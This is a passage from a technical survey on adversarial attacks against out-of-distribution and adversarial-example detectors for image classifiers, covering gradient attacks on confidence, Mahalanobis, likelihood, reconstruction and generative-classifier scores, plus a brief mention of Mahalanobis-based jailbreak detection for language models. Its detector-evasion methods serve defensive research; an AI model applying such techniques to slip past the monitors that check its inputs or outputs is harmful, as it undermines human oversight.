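An attacker doesn't always need access to the network itself. In the same paper, the experimenters attacked a commercial content-moderation model from Clarifai that returned only scores for five categories, such as "safe", "explicit" and "gore". They estimated the gradient by submitting slightly different images and comparing the scores. The model initially classified all 30 images, which were digits, small pictures of clothing and noise, as "safe". After about 3,000 queries on average, the attack could move each image into any of the other four categories, with a mean confidence of 0.7. The experiment didn't involve an OOD detector, but it shows that an outsider can raise the confidence score that some detectors use.

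Researchers have proposed many better scores since 2019, and most of the newer ones fare no better under attack. Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD against several of them on standard CIFAR-10 networks in 2026. Besides the confidence, energy and ODIN scores, they tested three newer methods:

- GEN computes a generalised entropy from the class probabilities.
- fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes.
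- PRO, from 2025, perturbs each input so as to lower its score, which tends to fall further for outliers. It works on top of another score.

The table gives the AUC after the attack on the outliers, averaged over six outlier sets.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| GEN | 56.9 | 24.1 | 3.5 |
| ODIN | 52.6 | 25.9 | 5.6 |
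| fDBD | 69.5 | 43.5 | 17.9 |
| PRO with GEN | 73.0 | 41.3 | 10.5 |
| PRO with fDBD | 74.9 | 47.6 | 19.6 |

With a perturbation of two grey levels, the confidence score is barely better than guessing and accepts 92.6% of attacked outliers at the usual threshold. With eight grey levels, every score in the table accepts at least 99.5%. Energy does no better than confidence, which is consistent with both scores depending on the logits, since raising one logit far enough raises both. Methods that use features or apply their own input perturbation degrade more slowly, but all of them do worse than guessing at four grey levels.

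The attack followed the gradient of the underlying score. ODIN and PRO alter the input before scoring it, so the attack may not have targeted the final score that decides acceptance, and a better-matched attack could lower their results further. Stoica and colleagues also propose a test-time smoothing defence.

They also attacked in the other direction, lowering the scores of CIFAR-10 images to make the detector reject them. This was harder. At 8/255, the AUC of the confidence score fell to 27.9, compared with 3.8 when they attacked the outliers, and PRO with fDBD kept an AUC of 54.1. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, and it reversed for the energy score, which had an AUC of 2.1 when they attacked the familiar images and 5.2 when they attacked the outliers.

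### Large pretrained networks and feature distances

Larger networks with more pretraining separate near outliers much better. The vision transformer in Fort's experiments distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 98.0 using the Mahalanobis score, slightly above a human benchmark of about 96. Fort tested whether its features were also harder to shift with small perturbations, using 128 CIFAR-10 images as the attacked outliers and a perturbation limit of 1/255.

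| Score | Clean AUC | AUC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7 | below 10 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured to one Gaussian cloud fitted to the whole training set without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \max_c\,-\big(M_c(x)-M_0(x)\big)$$

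Here $M_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and $M_0$ is the squared distance to the cloud for all the data. Subtracting $M_0$ probably gives a better result because many pixel changes move the features towards the training data in general, which shortens both distances, so the subtraction cancels much of the attacker's gain. The attacker has to find a change that brings the image closer to one class without bringing it closer to the data as a whole. But Fort reports only one attack, with an arbitrarily chosen step size, so 71.8 is an upper bound that more steps or random restarts might lower.

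Averaging the scores of several networks also helped. Fort attacked the average, so a pixel change that raised one network's score but lowered another's gained the attacker little. Ensembles and the relative distance improved robustness the most in the study, and they worked in combination.

Comparing the transformer with small networks needs care, because the transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels. The experiment enlarged each CIFAR picture to that size before applying the attack, so the attacker could change 442,368 values, 144 times the 3,072 in the original picture. By the linear calculation, more values allow a larger total effect at the same ε. Fort also found that working at lower resolution made detectors more robust. An attacker who can submit only the original small picture therefore has less freedom than the one in this experiment, but an attacker who controls the input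 to a camera system working at full resolution has just as much.

CLIP, in the last row of the table, is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. It can serve as a detector without any training on CIFAR if the user lists the names of the familiar classes and the expected outlier classes. The score is the best match among the familiar names minus the best match among the outlier names, so an attacker can raise the first term, lower the second, or do both. This was the most fragile of the methods Fort tested, even though the detector had the outliers' class names in advance. The test used one scoring rule and dates from 2022, so later vision-language detectors may behave differently.

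### Detectors that face an attack on the classifier

Distance scores have a better reputation for robustness than Fort's figures suggest, partly because of the kind of attack researchers have used. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors with four attacks on in-distribution images, all aimed at the classifier rather than the detection score. Two were a single-step relative of PGD and a version of PGD that visibly changed a small square of the image, with no limit on the size of the change. The table shows the AUC for the other two, ordinary PGD and DeepFool, with altered images in place of outliers. The PGD radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

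| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 39.6 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 65.1 |

Much of the pattern comes from how the two attacks work. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class and stops just over the boundary, where two classes nearly tie and confidence is low. The confidence score therefore flags many of its images on CIFAR-10. PGD continues until the wrong class has a very high probability. On ImageNet, its images nearly always got a higher energy score than unmodified photographs, so an energy detector would accept them more readily.

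The Mahalanobis detector detected ImageNet images perturbed by PGD almost perfectly, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to its use of the features' covariance. But PGD's objective didn't include the features' distance to the class means, and the attack evidently left them in unusual positions. The detector loses its advantage when an attacker adds that distance to the objective, as Fort did. The near-perfect score therefore shows only that the detector can catch perturbations of in-distribution images when the attack doesn't take the detector into account. Lorenz and colleagues propose a four-level roadmap for testing in which attacks adapted to the defence are the last level, though they don't regard passing that level as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

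### Why outlier exposure does not help

Post-hoc scores depend on what the classifier learned, so one possible remedy is to change its training, as outlier exposure does. This works very well on unaltered outliers. Meinke and colleagues attacked a network trained with outlier exposure and a normally trained one at ε = 0.01, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset for both.

| Outliers | Normal training: clean | Normal training: attacked | Outlier exposure: clean | Outlier exposure: attacked |
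|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.8 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 93.1 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| Smooth noise | 98.0 | 0.7 | 99.9 | 1.5 |

The failure also occurs with larger images. With ImageNet photographs of animals as the in-distribution set, the outlier-exposed network's AUC fell under attack from 96.9 to 0.2 on flowers, from 99.7 to 0.4 on aircraft and from 99.9 to 1.8 on cars. Using the energy score doesn't prevent the failure either. The AUC of a detector that combined the energy score with training outliers fell from 99.3 to 0.0 on house numbers.

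The outlier-exposure loss constrains a network's output at each training outlier but doesn't limit how steeply the confidence rises nearby. The linear calculation started with ten equal logits, which minimise that loss, yet a change of 0.01 per pixel raised the confidence to 71%. Even if the gradient is zero at the outlier, the confidence can rise sharply a short distance away.

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, leaves a similar gap because the network learns only from perturbed in-distribution images. *Better the Devil you Know* attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 8/255. Attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images reached their target class 22.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for ImageNet pictures, 54.9% for VOC12 photographs, 87.9% for Gaussian noise and only 5.1% for handwritten digits. The protection had clearly failed to extend from the training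 images to most other inputs. Reaching the target class isn't the same as passing a detector, however, and the successful noise images had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for clean CIFAR-10 images.

### Noise is an unreliable test

Noise gives the most contradictory results in these experiments. Under attacks of the same radius, the outlier-exposed CIFAR-10 network's AUC fell to 1.5 on smooth noise but was still 98.2 on uniform noise. In uniform noise, every pixel value is drawn independently. To make smooth noise, Meinke and colleagues blurred uniform noise and stretched the result to the full range of brightness, which leaves soft blobs of colour. Neighbouring pixels then resemble each other, as they do in photographs, and this may be why the attack succeeds on smooth noise.

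The high figure for uniform noise may also overstate the detector's robustness. Meinke and colleagues doubt that their attack found the worst case, and the results for their own detector, ProoD, support that doubt. Its adversarial and guaranteed AUCs are nearly equal on house numbers, but on uniform noise they are 94.7 and 35.0, so either the proven bound is unusually loose there or the attack is unusually weak.

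The attack's success also depends on the network's design. In the ODIN experiment, PGD at 16/255 got only 4.2% of Gaussian noise images past the detector when the network was a DenseNet, which has many connections between layers. Nearly all of the noise images got through with a wide residual network.

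## Do detectors based on likelihood, reconstruction or generative classifiers hold up better?

Training a classifier to separate ten classes doesn't constrain its output for anything else, which attackers can exploit. A generative model instead learns the distribution $p(x)$ of the training images. If the model is good, $p(x)$ should be low for anything unlike those images, including a perturbed outlier, because a photo of a chimpanzee with faint noise added still isn't a CIFAR-10 image. The idea of filtering a network's inputs this way dates back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

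### Computing a likelihood with a flow

A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that converts an image $x$ into a list $z$ of equally many numbers. Training adjusts $f$ so that the lists for training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density has a simple formula. The log-likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

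The first term is the log-density of the Gaussian at $z$. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ expands a small region around $x$ to ten times its volume, it covers ten times as much of the Gaussian, so the density at $x$ is ten times the Gaussian density at $z$. Glow and RealNVP, two well-known flows, use layers that make the determinant in the second term easy to compute.

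Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A lower value means a higher likelihood. With 256 grey levels, a model that assigned equal probability to all possible images would give every image 8 bits per dimension.

### House numbers score above the training images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared its likelihoods for unseen CIFAR-10 images and unaltered images of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so a likelihood-based detector would rank the outliers as more familiar. The gap adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 pixel values.

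The same reversal occurred between pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder. It did not occur when Glow was trained on house numbers and the outliers came from CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

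For a simplified Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate explanation. CIFAR-10 and house numbers have similar average pixel values, so the expected difference in log-likelihood depends mainly on how much the pixels vary:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

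The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds that of the house numbers in the three colour channels. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares can't be negative, so the house numbers get the higher likelihood whatever the weights. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, so an attacker can raise an image's likelihood by lowering its contrast, without access to the model.

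A more accurate model would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model is exactly right. Nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 55 from the centre, yet the density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical sample. An input at the centre therefore gets the best possible score even though it resembles no sample. This part of the weakness comes from using density as a score. Nalisnick and colleagues also point to the models, which seem to capture low-level statistics more than meaning, and they leave open how much of the failure is a fundamental limit of likelihoods in high dimensions.

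### Attacks on the likelihood

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, ran PGD on Glow and RealNVP with the log-likelihood as the objective. They changed each value in uniform noise images by at most eight grey levels, which raised the likelihood Glow assigned them to about that of real CIFAR-10 images. One noise image ended at 4.2 bits per dimension. They showed example images but reported no AUC, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

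They measured the effect of the opposite attack, which lowers the likelihood of familiar images, on whole test sets. The table gives average bits per dimension for Glow on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used only perturbed images, and hybrid training used equal numbers of perturbed and clean images.

| Training | No change | 1 grey level | 2 grey levels | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
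| Normal | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2 million |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

A change of two grey levels is enough to make the normally trained model give a photograph a lower density than a model that assigns all images the same density. Ordinary camera noise can be as large, so an accurate density for photographs would hardly behave this way. The weakness therefore comes from the trained model rather than from the use of likelihood. Pope and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian model centred on the input, the most damaging perturbation points in the direction in which the data vary least. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a fine speckle is probably close to such a direction.

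Hybrid training makes the likelihood much less sensitive to attack, but that does not necessarily improve detection. In the simplest case that Pope and colleagues analyse, a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, adversarial training increases the variance without moving the mean. The likelihood then changes less under attack but still ranks inputs by their distance from the mean, so the AUC and every decision at the 95% threshold stay the same. Hybrid training may change the ranking in Glow, but only a test on perturbed outliers could show whether it does.

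Several corrections address the failure on ordinary outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues mention combining scores from an ensemble of models, and also including outliers in training. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) suggests a second threshold that rejects inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high. A likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model that captures general image statistics, so that flat, simple images no longer score higher just because they are simple.

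An attacker can include any of these corrections in the objective. If the detector uses two thresholds, the attacker raises the score only until it falls between them. A likelihood ratio might slow an attack without stopping it, as the relative Mahalanobis distance did. That distance also subtracts a background term, and it held up better than the plain distance in Fort's attack. Simpler densities, such as Gaussian mixtures attached to a classifier, at least allow proofs about inputs far from the data.

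### Reconstruction error and the decoder's range

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $e$, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the image from the code. It trains only on familiar images, in the hope that it will rebuild other images badly. The detection score is minus the reconstruction error:

$$S_{\text{rec}}(x) = -\lVert x - d(e(x)) \rVert_2$$

This score is common in one-class novelty detection, where the training set contains a single class, such as the digit 8, and everything else counts as novel. It too can fail without an attacker. *ARAE* (2020) notes that an autoencoder trained on 8s can also reconstruct a 1. The score is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate through the decoder and encoder to adjust an outlier so that its reconstruction matches it more closely.

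How far the error can fall depends on the images the decoder is able to produce. Call this set R. The reconstruction always lies in R, so its distance from the perturbed image can't be smaller than the distance from that image to R. Moving the image by δ shortens that distance by at most the length of δ:

$$\lVert x+\delta - d(e(x+\delta))\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \text{dist}(x,R) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

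In the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-sized image, the perturbation δ has a Euclidean length of at most 0.55. If the nearest image in R is 5 units from the outlier, the error therefore stays above 4.4 for any perturbation in that ball. If R contains an image very similar to the outlier, the encoder may miss that image's code when given the unperturbed outlier, but a small perturbation can steer the encoder to it. Reconstruction is therefore a sound principle against perturbed outliers as long as the decoder can produce only familiar images, but it is vulnerable when the decoder can produce much more.

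The inequality gives no protection to familiar images. An attacker can disturb the encoder so that it gives a genuine 8 the wrong code, and the reconstruction is badly distorted.

The robust novelty detectors constrain the autoencoder's code. *ARAE* uses adversarial training to penalise codes that change a lot when the input changes slightly, on the idea that stable codes capture more meaningful features. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) projects the code onto principal components learned from the known class, which is meant to remove the effect of a perturbation and restrict the code to that class. By the inequality, a stable code mainly helps prevent the detector from rejecting familiar images, while restricting the codes that reach the decoder shrinks R and so helps the detector reject outliers.

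### One generative model per class

A generative classifier learns a separate distribution $p(x\mid y)$ for each class $y$ and classifies with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

An image of a bus then has to resemble the buses the model has learned to generate, not just fall on the bus side of a boundary. But the division can still produce high confidence for an outlier that fits no class. If the outlier has likelihood $10^{-50}$ under one class and $10^{-60}$ under the others, the confidence is almost exactly 1.

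Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, prevent this in their analysis-by-synthesis model, ABS. It contains one variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. This type of autoencoder also puts a probability distribution on its codes, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For each class, ABS classifies an image in four steps:

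1. It tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the highest bound.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent, looking for the best explanation of the image that the class can offer.
3. It records the resulting bound $\ell_y(x)$, which depends mainly on the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction.
4. It computes $p(y\mid x) = (e^{\alpha\ell_y(x)}+\eta)\,/\,\sum_c (e^{\alpha\ell_c(x)}+\eta)$, where α is a learned scale and η a small positive constant.

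If every likelihood is much smaller than η, all ten terms are nearly equal and the confidence approaches 10%. At test time, Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with the search in the first two steps because the encoder is itself a network that perturbations can mislead.

They attacked ABS and several other models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly after the best attack on each model. "Binary ABS" first rounds every pixel to black or white. The adversarially trained network was trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3.

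| Model | Clean | l2, 1.5 | l-infinity, 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

ABS does poorly in the l-infinity column because it measures error by squared distance. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 8.4, and a norm of 2.3 was enough to fool ABS on half of the images.

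These attacks all started from real digits. Schott and colleagues also ran a test much closer to an attack on an OOD detector, in which they started from random noise and altered it to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. The standard and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on images that did not look like digits. ABS made no such confident predictions on images unlike the training data, but the evidence is a set of example images, with no detection rates.

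The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used numerically estimated gradients, attacks that need only the final label, and an attack built for ABS that repeatedly blends in a little of the best reconstruction from a wrong class. They also derived a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change the label. The bound averages 0.69 in l2 length and doesn't depend on any attack, but it assumes that the search finds the best code.

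Li and colleagues built faster generative classifiers that keep the encoder and draw ten random codes per class. Their detectors reject an image if $p(x)$ is low, if $p(x,y)$ is low for the predicted class, or if the class probabilities are unusual for that class. On CIFAR-10 images of only airplanes and frogs, the classifiers labelled between 67% and 84% of images correctly under a PGD attack with a radius of 0.05. But the two likelihood rules failed to detect attacks at a radius of 0.1, even though people could see the changes. Most of the attacks targeted only the classifier. One that also targeted the detector was detected less often but fooled the classifier less often.

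*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated the most robust of these classifiers and found that trying a few thousand random perturbations reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. The ten random codes made the likelihood estimates so noisy that the classifier mislabelled even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until it was mislabelled. This flaw comes from the implementation, since drawing more codes fixes it, although that slows classification.

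### Why natural images are harder

ABS reached only 54% accuracy in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, and the purely generative classifiers that Li and colleagues tried stayed below 50%. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) reached 84% with a version of Glow that has one Gaussian per class. They also tested whether its likelihood could expose adversarial examples. An attack succeeded if it produced a wrong label and a likelihood above the detector's threshold. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded within an l2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST and about 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover two versions of the model.

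| Attack on classifier and detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, which follows gradients | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary attack, which sees only decisions | 0% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 detector would have looked strong if tested only with the gradient attack. The boundary attack starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the image under attack, staying within the region where the model accepts the input but mislabels it. It succeeds if there is a path through that region.

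Fetaya and colleagues looked for these paths by blending pairs of images from different classes. For MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, and the whole path stayed above the threshold for only 0.5% of pairs. For CIFAR-10, every blended image passed the threshold, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. The CIFAR-10 detector therefore accepted ambiguous inputs, such as an equal mixture of a frog and a truck, even without an attack.

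To find the cause, they placed MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but its likelihoods failed in the same way as on CIFAR-10. The class accounts for much of an image's appearance in plain MNIST, but most of a photograph's likelihood depends on details such as background and pose. A log-likelihood about 14 higher than that of every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence, whereas the log-likelihood of a whole CIFAR-10 image runs into the thousands. Getting the class right therefore does little to improve the maximum-likelihood training objective, and a wrong label barely lowers an image's likelihood.

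Better training could improve this, but Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can fail. Their example relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 is surrounded by a thin shell extending to radius 1.01. Class A has 99.9% of its probability in the shell and 0.1% in the ball. Class B has 0.0001% in the ball and the rest far away. A point in the ball is then 1,000 times more likely to belong to A than to B.

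A model could describe B perfectly but spread A evenly over the ball and shell. Volume grows so fast with radius that the ball makes up only about $5\times10^{-14}$ of the total, so the model gives A almost no probability there and labels every point in the ball as B. The model's average error over the data is tiny. Yet an attacker can move nearly any point of class A inwards by at most 0.01 and get the wrong label, while the point's likelihood under the model rises by a factor of about 19 million. Any likelihood threshold that accepts the original point would therefore also accept the altered one.

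Generative classification therefore offers no general guarantee, because a region can have very low probability and still be a short distance from half the data. The proof doesn't show that real images have this geometry, and the results for ABS suggest that handwritten digits do not. On CIFAR-10, the immediate problem is the models and their training objective.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they produce much better pictures than the flows and autoencoders of 2018 and 2019. They can also serve as generative classifiers. To classify an image, one adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise given each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists adversarial robustness among the strengths of generative classifiers. *Diffusion Models are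 Robust Pretrainers* (2025) instead trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training.

Results for a related defence, diffusion purification, are a reason for caution. It adds noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The random noise and many denoising steps make gradients noisy and computationally demanding, so early attacks were weak. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a more thorough evaluation found the gains overestimated, and that another, which controlled the randomness, reduced robustness to 16.8%. The 2026 paper also describes purification's reliance on randomness as vulnerable to adaptive attacks. These findings concern classification accuracy, but a detector that scores an image by how much denoising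 changes it would use the same random steps, so evaluating it would require the same controls.

Such a detector would also have a version of the autoencoder's problem. If it adds little noise, the model can restore almost any image, including an outlier, but if it adds a lot, familiar images change too. The noise level therefore affects how many outliers the model can reproduce, and so how much an attacker can gain.

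## Are adversarial examples themselves out-of-distribution, and can one detector catch both?

An attacker can perturb a familiar image, such as a photograph of a cat, until the classifier labels it a dog. An attacker can also perturb an outlier, such as a house number, until the detector accepts it. The detector should reject the altered house number, but the right output for the altered cat is less obvious. The image still shows a cat, which is one of the classifier's classes, but rejecting it would prevent the system from reporting the wrong label.

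If perturbing an image always moved it out of the training distribution, a good outlier detector would catch adversarial examples, such as an altered photo of a cat, as well as unrelated images, such as house numbers. Several methods from 2017 and 2018 relied on this idea.

### Evidence that perturbed images are improbable

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution by measuring their likelihood under PixelCNN, a generative model. PixelCNN assigns a probability to each pixel value given the ones before it in reading order, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image. Song and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10, then perturbed test images by at most eight grey levels, using either random noise or one of four attacks on a classifier. The attacked images typically had a likelihood several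 orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although the model had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

Their detector ranks a new image among the N training images. If T of them have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

An image that ranks above only 499 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gets a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for clean test images, as they should be, but not for attacked images. The test worked best on attacks that make large changes.

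Random noise also lowered the likelihood but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less, so a low likelihood doesn't distinguish an attack from a less harmful disturbance. The test also rejects only images with a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues later found that PixelCNN, like Glow, gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Such a detector could therefore catch the altered cat image and accept an unaltered image of a house number.

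Song and colleagues also used the model to repair images by moving each one to a more probable neighbour before classification. They reported that this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. They thought it impractical to attack the whole pipeline because its gradients vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported such an attack, which reduced accuracy to 9% with changes of at most 0.031. Many images thus kept their wrong label even after the repair, so low probability can't be the whole reason adversarial examples work.

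### One score for outliers and attacks

Lee and colleagues made the most influential case for a single detector. They justify the Gaussian assumption behind their Mahalanobis score by a link to the softmax classifier. The squared distance from features $h$ to the mean of class c expands to

$$(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

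Because all classes share one covariance, the first term is the same for every class and cancels when Bayes' rule turns the distances into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, like the logits of a softmax classifier. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean gave about the same accuracy as the softmax. The distance itself keeps the first term, which grows when features become unusually large in any direction. The distance can therefore be used to detect abnormal inputs that aren't apparent from the class probabilities, whether they are outliers or adversarially altered images of cats.

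The full detector combines the scores $M_\ell$ of several layers. The experimenters fitted it in four steps:

1. At each layer, they averaged every feature map over the image, and computed the class means and the shared covariance from the training data.
2. They assembled a validation set of familiar images, labelled 1, and abnormal ones, labelled 0.
3. They nudged each validation image slightly to raise its score and recorded $M_\ell$ at every layer.
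4. They fitted a logistic regression, which chooses weights $\alpha_\ell$ so that $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$ separates the two groups. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

The validation set for outliers had 1,000 images from each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the one for attacks used 10% of the test images. The table gives the AUC for separating clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones on a residual network. In the last column, the detector had been given examples of only a single-step attack, which moves every pixel once by the full radius in the direction of the gradient's sign.

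| Attack on the classifier | Weights fitted on the same attack | Weights fitted on the single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Several smaller steps | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 |

The paper's introduction presents the 95.8 as a detection rate at the 95% threshold, but the results section gives it as an AUC.

These results support using the same method for both tasks more than using a single fitted detector, because the weights depend on the abnormal images in the validation set. When Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on single-step attacks and tested it on house numbers, the share of house-number images accepted as in-distribution rose from 3.6% to 24.2% for a CIFAR-10 network and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a CIFAR-100 network. They regard this as a sign of robustness, since the detector still beat ODIN tuned in the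 same way, and fitting on attacks removes the need to collect outliers. But an operator who doesn't know whether to expect attacks or outliers would lose detection accuracy by relying on one set of weights.

The idea is still in use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls the Mahalanobis distance a standard score for both outliers and adversarial examples, and uses it to detect jailbreaks, prompts that manipulate a language model into ignoring its restrictions. Its detector treats both harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones as legitimate inputs, so it detects manipulation rather than harm.

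### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

All four attacks in the table target only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already shown that such tests can be misleading. They tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one with full knowledge of it, and one who knew its design but not its parameters. Six of the ten did significantly worse than claimed even against the unaware attacker. The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

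Several of the detectors are second networks that learn to tell clean images from attacked ones. To fool such a network and the classifier together, the attacker merges them into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If $Z_i$ are the classifier's logits and $D$ is the detector's output, positive for images it considers attacked, the extra class gets the logit

$$Z_{K+1}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_{i\le K} Z_i(x)$$

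An attacker can merge a classifier and its detector into one classifier, with an extra class for inputs the detector flags. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, a detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so it wins, and an output of −0.5 gives it 4, so it loses. An ordinary attack that makes the merged classifier choose "dog" therefore also gets past the detector. One detector, which used the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Fooling both the classifier and this detector raised the average l2 size of the perturbation only from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small for people to see.

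A kernel density detector is closer to those used in OOD research. It gives an image a high score if many training images with the same label have similar features in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image scored higher than the original 80% of the time, even though the attacker had ignored the detector. The detector did catch this kind of attack on handwritten digits, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack that drops to zero once the image scores higher than half the training images. The attack then succeeded, but the average perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

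Carlini and Wagner also traced one apparent difference between clean and attacked digits to the dataset. Attacked images had more weight on certain principal components, which were concentrated in the border pixels. Those pixels are almost always zero in clean digits, and the attacks had changed them. CIFAR-10 showed no such difference. They conclude that the properties people had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. A perturbation can make an image statistically unusual, but an attacker who knows which statistic a detector checks can usually avoid changing it.

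### Matching the statistics of natural inputs

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, turned this into a general attack that needs no redesign for each detector. Their statistical indistinguishability attack perturbs a batch of images together so that their features resemble those of natural images at every layer:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\gamma\sum_{i}\text{MMD}_i(G,\,X+\Delta)\;+\;\sum_{j} L\big(x_j+\delta_j,\,t_j\big)$$

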